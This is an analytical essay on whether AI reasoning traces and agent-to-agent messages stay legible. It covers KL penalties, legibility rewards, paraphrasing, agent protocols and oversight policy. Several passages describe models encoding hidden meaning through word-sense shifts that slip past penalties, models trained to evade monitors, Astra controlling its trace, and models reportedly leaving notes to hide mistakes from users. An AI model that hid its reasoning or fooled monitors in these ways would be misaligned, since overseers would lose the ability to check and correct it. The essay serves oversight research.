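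The press report about OpenAI's Astra was about this second kind of looping. Raschka explains that reusing layers doesn't in itself suppress written reasoning. It may let a model write fewer intermediate steps, but so does making the model larger. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra goes through three or four loops, based on the chief scientist's comparison with GPT-4. *What is neuralese?* notes that outsiders have no direct evidence for OpenAI's reassurance about the number of steps.

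A looped model may also be able to do more hidden reasoning than its depth per token suggests. In an ordinary transformer, the last layers' results can return to the first layers only through a written token. Some looped designs let early passes on one token read the cache from later passes on previous tokens, which could let hidden reasoning build up over a whole response. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how Astra's cache works.

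Tests of what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning are more informative than guesses about its design. Subramani gave it questions that require several facts in sequence and found that, without a chain of thought, it did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of problems chosen to illustrate the difference, Sol did badly throughout, while Astra's results ranged from good to bad.

Other researchers measure this ability by how long a task takes people. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had 50% reliability on questions that take people about three minutes. That length had doubled roughly every year since 2019. For Astra, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for maths alone.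 The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the tests. Even the low end is far above the trend, and the same researchers had expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028.

Astra may also differ from earlier models in size and training, so these results don't show that looping caused the jump. But they weaken Schulz's argument that the steps of a hard task have to pass through the text. That argument still applies to work that would take a person a day, but Astra can apparently do many half-hour problems without writing down any of the steps.

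## What keeps a model trained on human text close to human language?

Long tasks still have to pass through text, and a language model starts reinforcement learning with strong habits in how it uses text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* calls these habits a "natural language prior". During pretraining, a model predicts human writing best if it treats each word as people do, so its words should start out with their human meanings. Its skills also depend on human language. A model learns algebra from pages where people work in equations and short sentences, and writing in that style helps it use the skill. An invented string for "subtract three from both sides" has no connection to that skill until training builds one.

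Redwood Research says this argument holds only if training has put limited pressure on the text for other purposes. Reinforcement learning adds that kind of pressure. How well the habits learned from human text survive it depends on how easily training can find an alternative and how much reward the alternative gets.

### A new code has to turn up by chance

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes. If a model gives a certain kind of response with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average to produce one. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) averages this number over prompts to measure how good a starting point a model is for further training.

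Suppose a message in a new code requires ten word choices, each of which the model makes 1% of the time. The message has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so no training run will sample it. If the model could adopt the choices one at a time, each would turn up about once in a hundred attempts. But a half-adopted code may well work worse than English, because the model must also be able to read what it writes. Training would then favour English again. Dropping "the" or narrowing the meaning of "slow" is a small enough step to avoid this problem.

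Training can also make a model lose a good option that it had from the start. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, and apply REINFORCE, the basic method on which GRPO builds, with exact updates and no sampling noise. The probability of the best response falls almost to zero and takes a very long time to recover, although the average reward rises throughout. A model could lose an efficient code in this way while it gets better at reasoning in English, or just as easily lose a readable solution while it gets better at a clipped one.

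### How much room is there in English?

MattN, commenting on 1a3orn's typology, suggests that a model could pack extra information into its choice of words. It could call a plan firm, robust, sound, reliable, reasonable, accurate, clear or smart, and a choice among eight words can carry three bits. 1a3orn replies that the choice already carries information, since a reasonable plan may not be a robust one. A model that used these adjectives as arbitrary signals would lose distinctions it can already use. 1a3orn also points to evidence that models have difficulty reasoning in hidden codes even when researchers try to teach them.

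This is a good argument against a code unrelated to English, but it does little to rule out small shifts in meaning. If "robust" came to mean "passes the hidden tests", the new sense would build on the old one. 1a3orn expects some shifts like this but thinks they fall well short of a new language.

In *The unintelligibility is ours*, 1a3orn asks whether anyone has ever invented a language to solve a problem that wasn't about language. Lojban, a constructed language meant to be less ambiguous than ordinary ones, has played no part in any important scientific discovery. Calculus did need new notation, but people use it inside sentences in their own languages. Writing in existing languages can also become denser. A good essay by George Orwell contains far more information per word than a typical reasoning trace, and people can still read it.

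Several commenters point out a weakness in the comparison with people. People use language mainly to talk to one another, so they have to keep it understandable, but a model can get its reward even if nobody else understands its reasoning trace. If DeepSeek V3.2's shorthand copies human notes, as 1a3orn argues, that suggests the model is still using human language. But one person's hurried notes can be nearly unreadable to anyone else, and a model trained on many such notes has plenty of unreadable English to imitate.

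Models also reason worse in forms of text that are rare in their training data. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that restricting models' reasoning to Latin or Chinese script improved results on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

The habits a model learns from human text affect even languages it has never seen. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) gave two copies of Llama 3 random names, such as "watopo", for groups of coloured shapes that varied in shape, colour and number. The agents then used the names in a referential game. Over four rounds, similar groups came to have more similar names and the agents reused parts of names more often, so the names began to develop the kind of structure that makes a human language learnable. The prompts may have encouraged this, because they listed the three attributes separately. When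 the researchers passed the languages on to new agents, they became easier to learn, but some ended up with degenerate vocabularies unlike those of human languages. A model's habits may therefore make an invented code easier to work out without turning it into English.

### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning seems to preserve a model's habits better than one might expect, given that it doesn't reward wording. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or using software tools. Some copies learned by SFT and others by reinforcement learning, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. When the two kinds of copy did equally well on the new task, the reinforcement learning copies kept nearly all their ability on unrelated tests, while the SFT copies lost much more. How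 much a model forgot depended closely on its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task.

The researchers compared four training methods to find out what kept the divergence small. Two trained the model on its own attempts, and two used text from elsewhere. In each pair, only one method also had the model learn from wrong answers, which made little difference. Models trained on their own attempts stayed closer to the starting model.

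Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions and with a reward of either 1 or 0, reinforcement learning ends at the model closest to the starting one among those that always succeed. Suppose a model solves a problem in plain English in 40% of attempts and in shorthand in 10%, and fails in the other 50%. Training removes the failures without favouring either style, so the ratio stays at 4:1 and the final model uses plain English 80% of the time and shorthand 20%.

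A length penalty removes this protection, because the theorem assumes that all correct answers receive the same reward. The theorem also gives little assurance about problems that the model can't solve in English, because the closest model that solves them may write differently. The experiments measured forgetting, not legibility, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models. Still, the result is consistent with the Qwen team's finding that RLVR leaves most word choices almost unchanged, and it explains why Sullivan and Koller's worst case is so unlikely.

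### What the KL penalty does

Developers can also hold a model near its starting point deliberately. With a KL penalty, training maximises

E[R] − b · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where R is the reward, π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and b is the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. This requires R(y) − b ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to have the same value for every response y, which rearranges to

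π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/b).

The trained model therefore keeps the reference model's probabilities, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose the reference model uses shorthand in 1% of its attempts, and shorthand gets 0.1 more reward than plain English. Under the penalty, the odds of shorthand can grow by a factor of exp(0.1/b).

| Strength of penalty (b) | Growth in the odds | Share of shorthand at the optimum |
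|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 times | 6.9% |
| 0.02 | 148 times | 60% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 times | 99.6% |

A modest change in b is enough to turn a model that hardly ever uses shorthand into one that uses little else. Even if shorthand began at one attempt in a million, it would take over at any b below about 0.007.

The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but actual training may not get that far. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing shorthand on each attempt and makes eight attempts per problem, it would work through about 125,000 problems on average before writing any. The difficulty of finding very rare codes is therefore a better safeguard against them than a weak penalty.

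Developers have a reason to keep the penalty weak. Huang and colleagues point out that a model can't improve much if a strong penalty ties it to its starting point. They recommend using a stronger penalty and periodically replacing its reference model with the latest version of the model in training. *ARMOR* (2026) similarly uses the best model so far as the reference, and describes this as closer to what developers do in long training runs.

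Replacing the reference model makes the penalty a much weaker safeguard against drift from human language. Each round multiplies the odds of shorthand again. With b at 0.1, its share would rise from 1% to 2.7% in the first round, 60% after five rounds and 99.6% after ten, provided each round ran to its optimum. Ten rounds at 0.1 have the same effect as one round at 0.01. The penalty still prevents sudden changes, but it no longer measures the distance from the model that learned from human text.

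### How meaning shift escapes it

The penalty compares the probabilities of pieces of text, so it restrains a change only if the reference model gives the new text a low probability. English often lets a writer choose between words. Suppose a model reports on servers, and the reference model writes "slow" half the time and "sluggish" the other half, whatever the delay. A second agent has come to treat "slow" as meaning over 400 milliseconds and "sluggish" as meaning less, and following this convention increases the model's reward by 0.1.

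With b at 0.1, the value that held shorthand to 2.7%, the writer would follow the convention in 73% of its messages. At 0.01, it would follow it almost every time. If half the delays were over 400 milliseconds, both words would be as common as before, so word counts alone would not reveal the convention. By contrast, the penalty would strongly discourage calling a red light green, because the reference model would almost never do so.

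*ARMOR* identifies the general weakness, which is that a model can concentrate on a narrow set of shortcuts with little penalty, as long as the reference model sometimes uses them too. Meaning can even shift with no penalty if the writer's text stays the same and only the reader's interpretation changes. Lazaridou and colleagues restricted their speaker to human captions, and the listener still learned to read more into "Mike has a hat" than a person would.

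Keeping a model close to human text can also produce odd behaviour. In a comment on 1a3orn's typology, emanuelr describes a simulated lunar lander that keeps firing its rockets at random after it has landed, because training encouraged it to stay near its original random behaviour. A language model might similarly write filler that looks human but serves no purpose.

### Do developers still use the penalty?

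Many papers have dropped the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025) removed it "as a common practice", to let the model change more freely, and found that training remained stable. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets it to zero because the method has to teach a model to answer quickly or stop reasoning early, which the starting model rarely does. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) recommends different strengths for different subjects, with a weak penalty or none for maths. Others, such as *iGRPO* (2026), keep the penalty.

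*AGPO* (2026) suggests how much the penalty can reduce accuracy. On a standard set of maths problems, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 77.2% without the penalty and 76.3% with it at a strength of 0.001. Across five maths tests, the average difference was 1.3 percentage points. However, performance also declined when training without the penalty continued for hundreds of steps, so developers may have reason to restore it for longer runs.

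A KL penalty of strength 0.001 would do little to preserve a style of writing. By the formula, a reward advantage of only 0.005 would raise shorthand from 1% to 60%. The comparison is rough, because recipes differ in how they scale rewards and add up the penalty over tokens. But in published recipes for maths, where much of the reinforcement learning on reasoning takes place, the KL penalty is now either absent or too weak to be the main thing keeping traces in English.

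### Rewards and examples for readable language

DeepSeek chose a more direct measure for R1, a reward equal to the proportion of words in the trace that belong to the intended language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a test of this reward on a model with seven billion parameters. The reward kept the model's language stable, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. Maths scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people preferred the more readable output.

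The reward only measures which language the words are in. "Vantage illusions parted illusions" would get full marks because every word is English. The reward also doesn't entirely stop language mixing. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* still found mixing in R1, and V3.2's traces sometimes slipped into Chinese although DeepSeek used a similar reward there. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing such a reward made a small multilingual model more accurate, but the model then answered every question in English. The reward's effect on accuracy therefore depends on how well the model knows the language it has to use.

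Fine-tuning on readable traces gives a model a better starting point for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1 on a large collection of traces before this stage. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), some of them came from R1-Zero, after careful filtering and correction by human annotators. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as observing "better performance" than R1-Zero's with this kind of starting data. Readability and accuracy can evidently improve together, but this doesn't prove that readable language improves accuracy, because the traces may also have taught R1 better methods.

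Creating the SFT data took only about 3% of the GPU hours that DeepSeek reports for R1-Zero and R1 together (5,000 of 147,000). This figure doesn't include the annotators' time.

A developer that trains each model on its predecessor's traces could filter out the unreadable ones first, but this works only if enough readable traces remain. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, one commenter suspects that almost every o3 trace contains something odd, so that even a careful filter might have let some of o3's habits pass to later models. Fine-tuning can also make traces less readable, as it apparently did during o3's safety training. The quality of the examples matters more than whether SFT is used. Shenfeld and colleagues found something similar when they studied forgetting. A model trained by SFT on a reinforcement learning model's output forgot no more than that model had.

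### Making sure that a reader can use the trace

A developer could also have another model grade every trace for readability and reward high grades. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that rewarding text for looking readable does not necessarily preserve its meaning. Arun Jose raises the same worry in a comment on 1a3orn's typology. A model might learn to write tidy sentences that earn high grades while the important steps happen elsewhere or in disguised form. Schulz describes experiments in which researchers used reinforcement learning to train models to get past a monitor, and with enough training the models evaded it completely.

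Paraphrasing is a way to address the problem without grading the model's text. While the model is reasoning, a second model rewords each passage, and the first model has to continue from the new wording. If the paraphraser chooses at random among MattN's eight adjectives, the three bits hidden in the choice are lost. A private distinction between "slow" and "sluggish" would be lost too, so the model would do better to write "over 400 milliseconds". Paraphrasing during training gives the model a reason to express the information it needs in a way that survives rewording.

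Paraphrasing requires running a second model, and a careless rewording could remove a distinction that the reasoning depends on. The paraphraser would also probably leave names and technical terms unchanged. If "Redwood" had come to stand for all safety testing, the paraphraser might copy the word every time and preserve its private meaning.

Another approach is to reward traces that a reader can use. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. Kirchner and colleagues used such games in 2024 and, according to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), defined legibility by how well weak verifiers could reject bad responses. Bronson Schoen cites their work as evidence that legibility somewhat reduces performance.

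*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in newer models. In its method, REMUL, a speaker model writes a trace, and software cuts it off at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. Three listener models from different companies then continue the trace from each cut. The speaker earns a point for each of the nine continuations that reaches the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

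The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over four reasoning benchmarks. Another model graded the legibility of the traces, and a higher score means a more legible trace.

| Training | Accuracy | Legibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 93.2 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 54.0% | 91.1 |
| Reward for traces that listeners can follow only | 48.1% | 94.7 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 93.2 |
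| REMUL | 53.0% | 94.1 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the traces slightly less legible, as one would expect if rewarding results lets the wording become less clear. Rewarding only traces that others could follow lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, and by 2.2 points for Phi-4, the second model trained. Adding the two rewards together worked badly because they interfered with each other. REMUL separates them by first using reinforcement learning to make the trace easier to follow, then SFT on the final answer alone, which doesn't directly train the wording of the trace.

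Sivakumaran and colleagues stress that REMUL made both models more accurate than they were before training, by 1.8 points for Qwen and 1.5 for Phi-4. But a developer choosing between methods would compare REMUL with training for correct answers alone, which produced less readable traces but higher accuracy, by about 1 point for Qwen and 1.5 for Phi-4. The readable traces didn't generally have to be longer. On three of the four benchmarks, Qwen's became shorter and changed direction less often.

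The speaker probably didn't earn its reward by stating the answer early, which would have made a trace easy to continue but useless as a record. When the researchers forced Qwen to answer partway through its own trace, the trained version generally needed more of the trace than the original did to get the answer right.

The choice of listeners also mattered. On two of the benchmarks, the researchers tried REMUL with three copies of Qwen as the listeners. Accuracy hardly changed, but Qwen became only 0.6 or 0.7 points more likely to acknowledge that a hint had changed its answer, compared with 2.6 to 2.8 points with varied listeners. A listener with the same habits as the speaker can probably follow reasoning that other readers couldn't, so it is a poor substitute for an outside reader.

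These losses, a point or so of accuracy, may be a poor guide to how much accuracy a frontier model would lose if its developer kept its traces legible throughout training. The experiment used only 1,250 training questions, and it improved traces that were already highly legible. The developer of a frontier model would face a harder problem, because a much longer training run, often with a length penalty, would keep pushing the traces away from ordinary English.

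## Does the need to work with people and other systems keep messages readable?

A code is useless to anyone who hasn't learned it, so a system that communicates with outsiders has a reason to keep its messages readable even if its training would let them drift away from natural language. The effect depends on who the outsiders are, because each group needs to understand only some of the messages.

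| Who needs to understand | Messages they constrain | Messages they leave free |
|---|---|---|
| People who give instructions and read results | The request and the final answer | Everything in between |
| Agents from other makers | Messages that pass between companies' systems | Messages among one company's own agents |
| Newcomers and replacement models | Anything a later agent has to act on | Any code that newcomers can pick up quickly |
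| Auditors and engineers | Potentially every message | Whatever they never inspect |

A task may fail if a user, a partner agent or a newcomer misunderstands a message, so a reward for results gives some incentive to keep messages clear to them. Auditors usually read logs after the task is over, when their confusion can no longer affect the result, so the task reward gives no incentive to keep logs readable unless a developer adds one.

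### People at the ends and in the middle

Someone who asks an agent to book a trip reads the confirmation, not the messages that the agent exchanged with airlines and hotels, so user complaints can improve the confirmation without affecting those messages. But when one network writes both, habits can carry over. A model that learns to write clear answers may also write clearer working notes, but Claudish suggests that dense working language can spread to the answers too.

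A person who takes part throughout has more influence. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of Llama 3 agents and 15 mixed pairs. Each pair played the naming game from *Searching for Structure*, with 27 pictures and four to choose from each time. The players learned random names for 15 of the pictures and could then change them freely over four rounds.

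Pairs of people chose the right picture 52% of the time in the first round and 80% in the last. Pairs of a person and a model reached 66%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, and were still improving. The researchers had told everyone that their partner was human, and 9 of the 15 people paired with a model believed it.

Human pairs also had more varied vocabularies. In a final test with 27 pictures, 84% of their names were distinct (about 23 names), compared with 62% (about 17) for pairs of models. The models may have relied on the other pictures on offer to show which meaning of a repeated name was intended. Their names were also longer. In mixed pairs, the length and variety of the names were closer to those of human pairs.

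This suggests that the model adapted to the person more than the person adapted to the model. People had good reason to resist an awkward code, since they guessed only 47% of the original names correctly after studying them, while the model had the whole list in its prompt. But some of the resemblance may come from counting the person's own names along with the model's. The experiment also tested a tiny invented vocabulary, not English. Few messages between agents involve a person, and nobody could have taken part in all 70,000 exchanges on the message board in the Hugging Face incident.

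### Agents from other makers

Agents from different companies start with no shared private code. They can seldom use each other's internal states, and Sullivan and Koller found that even separate training runs of one model could have trouble following each other's traces. The agents do share human language, so English is a sensible choice for a first exchange, though it may be a poor one after many exchanges.

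*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) describes a trilemma between efficiency, versatility and portability. An efficient method costs little to run, a versatile one can carry many kinds of message, and a portable one takes developers little work to adopt. English can express almost anything, but a language model has to write and interpret each message. A fixed format for bank data is easy to adopt but can't be used to book a taxi. One large format for everything wouldn't solve the problem either, because, as *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) explains, supporting more types of message makes a protocol more complex, and so harder and more expensive to implement.

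Marro and colleagues' protocol, Agora, uses different methods for rare and frequent messages. In their first demonstration, an agent that manages guided tours in London needs weather forecasts from another company's agent.

1. The tour agent asks for a forecast in English, and the weather agent replies in English.
2. After several such exchanges, the agents negotiate a format. The request will contain a location and a date. The reply will give the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres, and one of four words: sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy.
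3. They record this in a protocol document, a plain-text description that contains everything another agent would need to use the format.
4. Each agent writes a small program to handle its side, so neither has to call its language model for a routine forecast.
5. Each later request includes an identifier computed from the document's text. A receiver that doesn't know the format can download the document and check that it is the right one. If a program fails, the agents go back to English.

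Negotiating the format and writing the programs cost $0.043, while an exchange in English cost $0.020 on average. If running the programs costs almost nothing, the agents save money from the third forecast onwards. In a larger demonstration, 85 assistants sent 1,000 requests to 15 services such as restaurants and taxi firms. The requests cost $7.67 in total with Agora and $36.23 with only English. The gap widened during the run as the agents shared more documents.

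The agents saved money mainly by taking the language model out of the exchange, not by shortening the message. A request such as {"location": "London, UK", "date": "2024-09-27"} is hardly shorter than the English question, but ordinary software can handle it if somebody has specified exactly what each field means. Pressure to cut costs can therefore favour a documented format over a private one when a message is common enough to be worth automating. Although such a format has no English grammar, a person with the documentation can read it more reliably than many English sentences.

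Agora's designers chose these tiers, so the demonstrations don't show what agents would do on their own. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) notes that agents can store and retrieve the documents without any central authority, so an auditor who finds only an identifier in an old log may have trouble locating the document it refers to. The meaning of a word can also shift while the format stays the same. On a foggy day, a language model filling in the weather field has to pick one of the four words, and the two agents could come to treat "cloudy" as a warning of fog, although the document never mentions fog.

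The two best-known public standards leave similar room for drift. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects models to tools and data. Each tool has a name, a list of the inputs it accepts and usually a description in ordinary language. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills, and agents exchange messages that can contain text, files or structured data. Both standards specify the outer format of a message so that software can check it, but they don't require the text inside to be good English, so "ka-3" is as valid as a full sentence about the third door. The receiving agent still has to understand the text, which is a strong reason to write plainly when two agents haven't worked together before, but only a weak one once they communicate regularly.

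A demonstration called GibberLink shows how easily people can mistake a designed format for a secret language. In February 2025, the developers Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko had two voice agents discuss a hotel booking by phone. Once the agents had established that both were AI systems, they switched from speech to rapid beeps, as the developers had instructed. The beeps carried ordinary text, encoded with a public software library for sending data as sound. A human listener couldn't follow the call, but anyone with the same software could decode it. The agents no longer had to produce or recognise speech, but they still used English words.

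### Newcomers and replacements

Agents that keep meeting new partners have less to gain from a private code. In the earlier example, a codebook took 40 tokens to explain and saved 3 tokens per message. If a newcomer who needs the explanation joins every ten messages, the agents save 30 tokens between arrivals and spend 40, so they would do better to keep using English. They avoid spending the 40 tokens if the newcomer already knows the code, which could happen if a developer replaces an agent with another copy of the same model or trains its successor on the old logs.

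Experiments with people suggest that newcomers and larger groups make languages more regular. Work by Kirby and colleagues on learning and communication supports the point about newcomers. In another 2019 experiment, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari asked groups of four and eight people to invent a language. The larger groups developed more systematic languages, and did so faster and more consistently. A likely reason is that members of a large group meet more competing words and share less history with each partner, so rules are more useful to them than lists of exceptions.

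Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that more structured vocabularies in their games were associated with more successful communication, whoever was playing, and with more consistent names for pictures the players hadn't seen before. They cite an experiment in which human groups adapted their language to the abilities of a minority of members. If machines do the same, adding an older model or a person to a team might keep the whole team's language simpler.

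None of this requires the language to be English. A regular code can be unlike any human language and still be easy to learn, and newcomers in GlossoGen picked up shorthand just by seeing it used. Turnover mostly discourages codes that are large, irregular or dependent on one pair's history. Those codes are also the hardest for an outsider to read, so turnover helps auditors too, but only to the extent that they can learn a code the way a newcomer does.

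### English outside, another code inside

A system can meet outsiders' needs without using English internally. It could accept requests and report results in English while its agents used a private code among themselves, with a translation step in between. Agent2Agent allows this by letting agents cooperate without revealing their internal memory or reasoning. In the experimental LatentMAS system, agents already pass caches to one another, and only the last one writes text.

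Whether coding internal messages saves tokens overall depends mainly on how many messages the agents exchange. Suppose a coded message uses 30 fewer tokens than an English one, and translating the request and the final report takes 500. A team that exchanges 200 internal messages saves 6,000 tokens, far more than the translation uses, but a team that exchanges ten saves only 300 and would do better to use English throughout. Translation may not even use extra tokens, since some agent has to write the final report anyway.

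The calculation changes if somebody wants to read the internal messages. Let s be the saving per coded message, c the cost of translating one, and f the share of messages that a reader wants translated. The average saving is then

s − fc.

If s is 30 and c is 45, translating every message turns the saving into a loss of 15 tokens per message. Translating one message in ten still saves an average of 25.5 tokens per message, and the developer breaks even when f is two-thirds. Using a cheaper model to translate could raise that share. A private code therefore offers much more to a developer that looks at logs only after something has gone wrong than to one that monitors every message as the agents send it.

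Translating a private code into natural language helps only if the translation is accurate. Linch points out that when a model reasons in natural language, people can check the text, and so can weaker models that developers have more reason to trust. A translator for a private code would have to learn the code first, and the easiest choice is the model that uses it or a closely related one. People would then depend on the system they are investigating to explain itself. Scribner mentions OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure that some models had left instructions for their future selves to hide mistakes from users, and a model that does this is a poor choice as the only translator of its own notes.

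An engineer might test a translator by turning a message into English and back into code, then checking that the receiving agent still acts correctly. Passing this test shows that the English kept the information the agent needed, but not that a person would understand it. If engineers trained the translator to pass the test, they would recreate Lee and colleagues' French–English–German game, in which the English deteriorated while the German improved.

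It would be better to give the translations to people, or to models that weren't involved in the training, and ask them to predict what the agents will do next. The test should include situations where a slightly wrong translation would lead to a different prediction. Otherwise, "few sides" could pass as a translation of "hexagon". The test would be slow and expensive for a code that keeps changing, because an engineer would have to repeat it after each change.

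Shifts in meaning pose a different problem, because nothing shows the translator that a message needs translating. If two agents use "slow" to mean delayed by more than 400 milliseconds, their messages still look like ordinary English and will probably pass through unchanged. The final report to the user could then use "slow" in that private sense.

### Who asks for readable messages?

The people who investigate failures have the clearest need to read internal messages. Eadicicco (2026), in *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?*, reports that METR examined about 1,300 raw reasoning traces to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Chris Painter, who helps lead METR, worries that future investigators will open the logs and find "just numbers everywhere". Painter also fears that as agents become harder to monitor, they will have more opportunity to do things their developers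 don't intend.

Even when agents' messages are readable, there can be too many for people to follow. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Eadicicco that following the logs of many agents could be like monitoring a thousand people talking out loud. According to SmarterArticles, Satya Nitta, a co-founder of Emergence, distinguished between being able to observe the agents in the company's simulated towns and being able to understand them.

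OpenAI has raised a similar concern about its model Astra. According to Eadicicco, the company reported in early September 2026 that its monitors would be less likely to catch undesirable behaviour from Astra's reasoning trace than from older models' traces. Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote in the trace. OpenAI said it would lose confidence in its current systems for detecting misaligned behaviour if the trend continued.

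In October, OpenAI said it was investing "significant resources" in monitoring. When CNN asked whether it planned to make future models easier to monitor, OpenAI referred the reporter to its existing documents. That amounts to a commitment to study the problem, but not to accept a specific loss of speed or performance to keep traces readable.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes stricter arrangements, under which every agent should have a distinct identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. Controls outside the model would enforce these limits and keep records that others could verify. For systems that could do serious harm, an external brake could pause, isolate or terminate unauthorised activity. According to Baronchelli, Microsoft also argues that developers should be able to monitor advanced agents before giving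 them more autonomy in research and development.

Microsoft wants independent records because a model's statements may not match its actions. Even if the agents' language became unreadable, such records could still show which agent deleted a file and when, without relying on any agent's account. They would be less help in working out why it did so, or in stopping a plan that the agents had discussed but not yet begun, because someone would still need to understand the messages for that.

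*Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (Giella, 2026) lists Microsoft's five main requests to US lawmakers: legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities, safety regulation with government evaluations, measures against misuse, preparation for incidents, and international cooperation. None of these is a rule about language. A government evaluator could presumably ask whether a system's messages are readable, but that would depend on how legislators wrote the rules. Existing law doesn't settle this either. The EU's AI Act, for example, has rules on automatic event logs for high-risk systems but doesn't prescribe a language for messages between agents.

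Microsoft's code of conduct for its own models is more specific. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, says it bars the models from hiding their reasoning. Scribner adds that it prohibits neuralese both in reasoning and in communication with other AI systems. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the code is still a 37-page draft from September 2026, and that Microsoft intends it to guide the development of its models in 2027 and beyond. The code would apply only to Microsoft's own models, and the company could still revise it.

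An auditor with access to Microsoft's systems could check that they contained no channel for numerical messages. A ban on private meanings would be much harder to enforce. Baronchelli recommends reading agents' words alongside their actions to learn what the words have come to mean. An auditor who did this for a word like "VETO" would have to check again later, since the agents could start responding differently to the same word.
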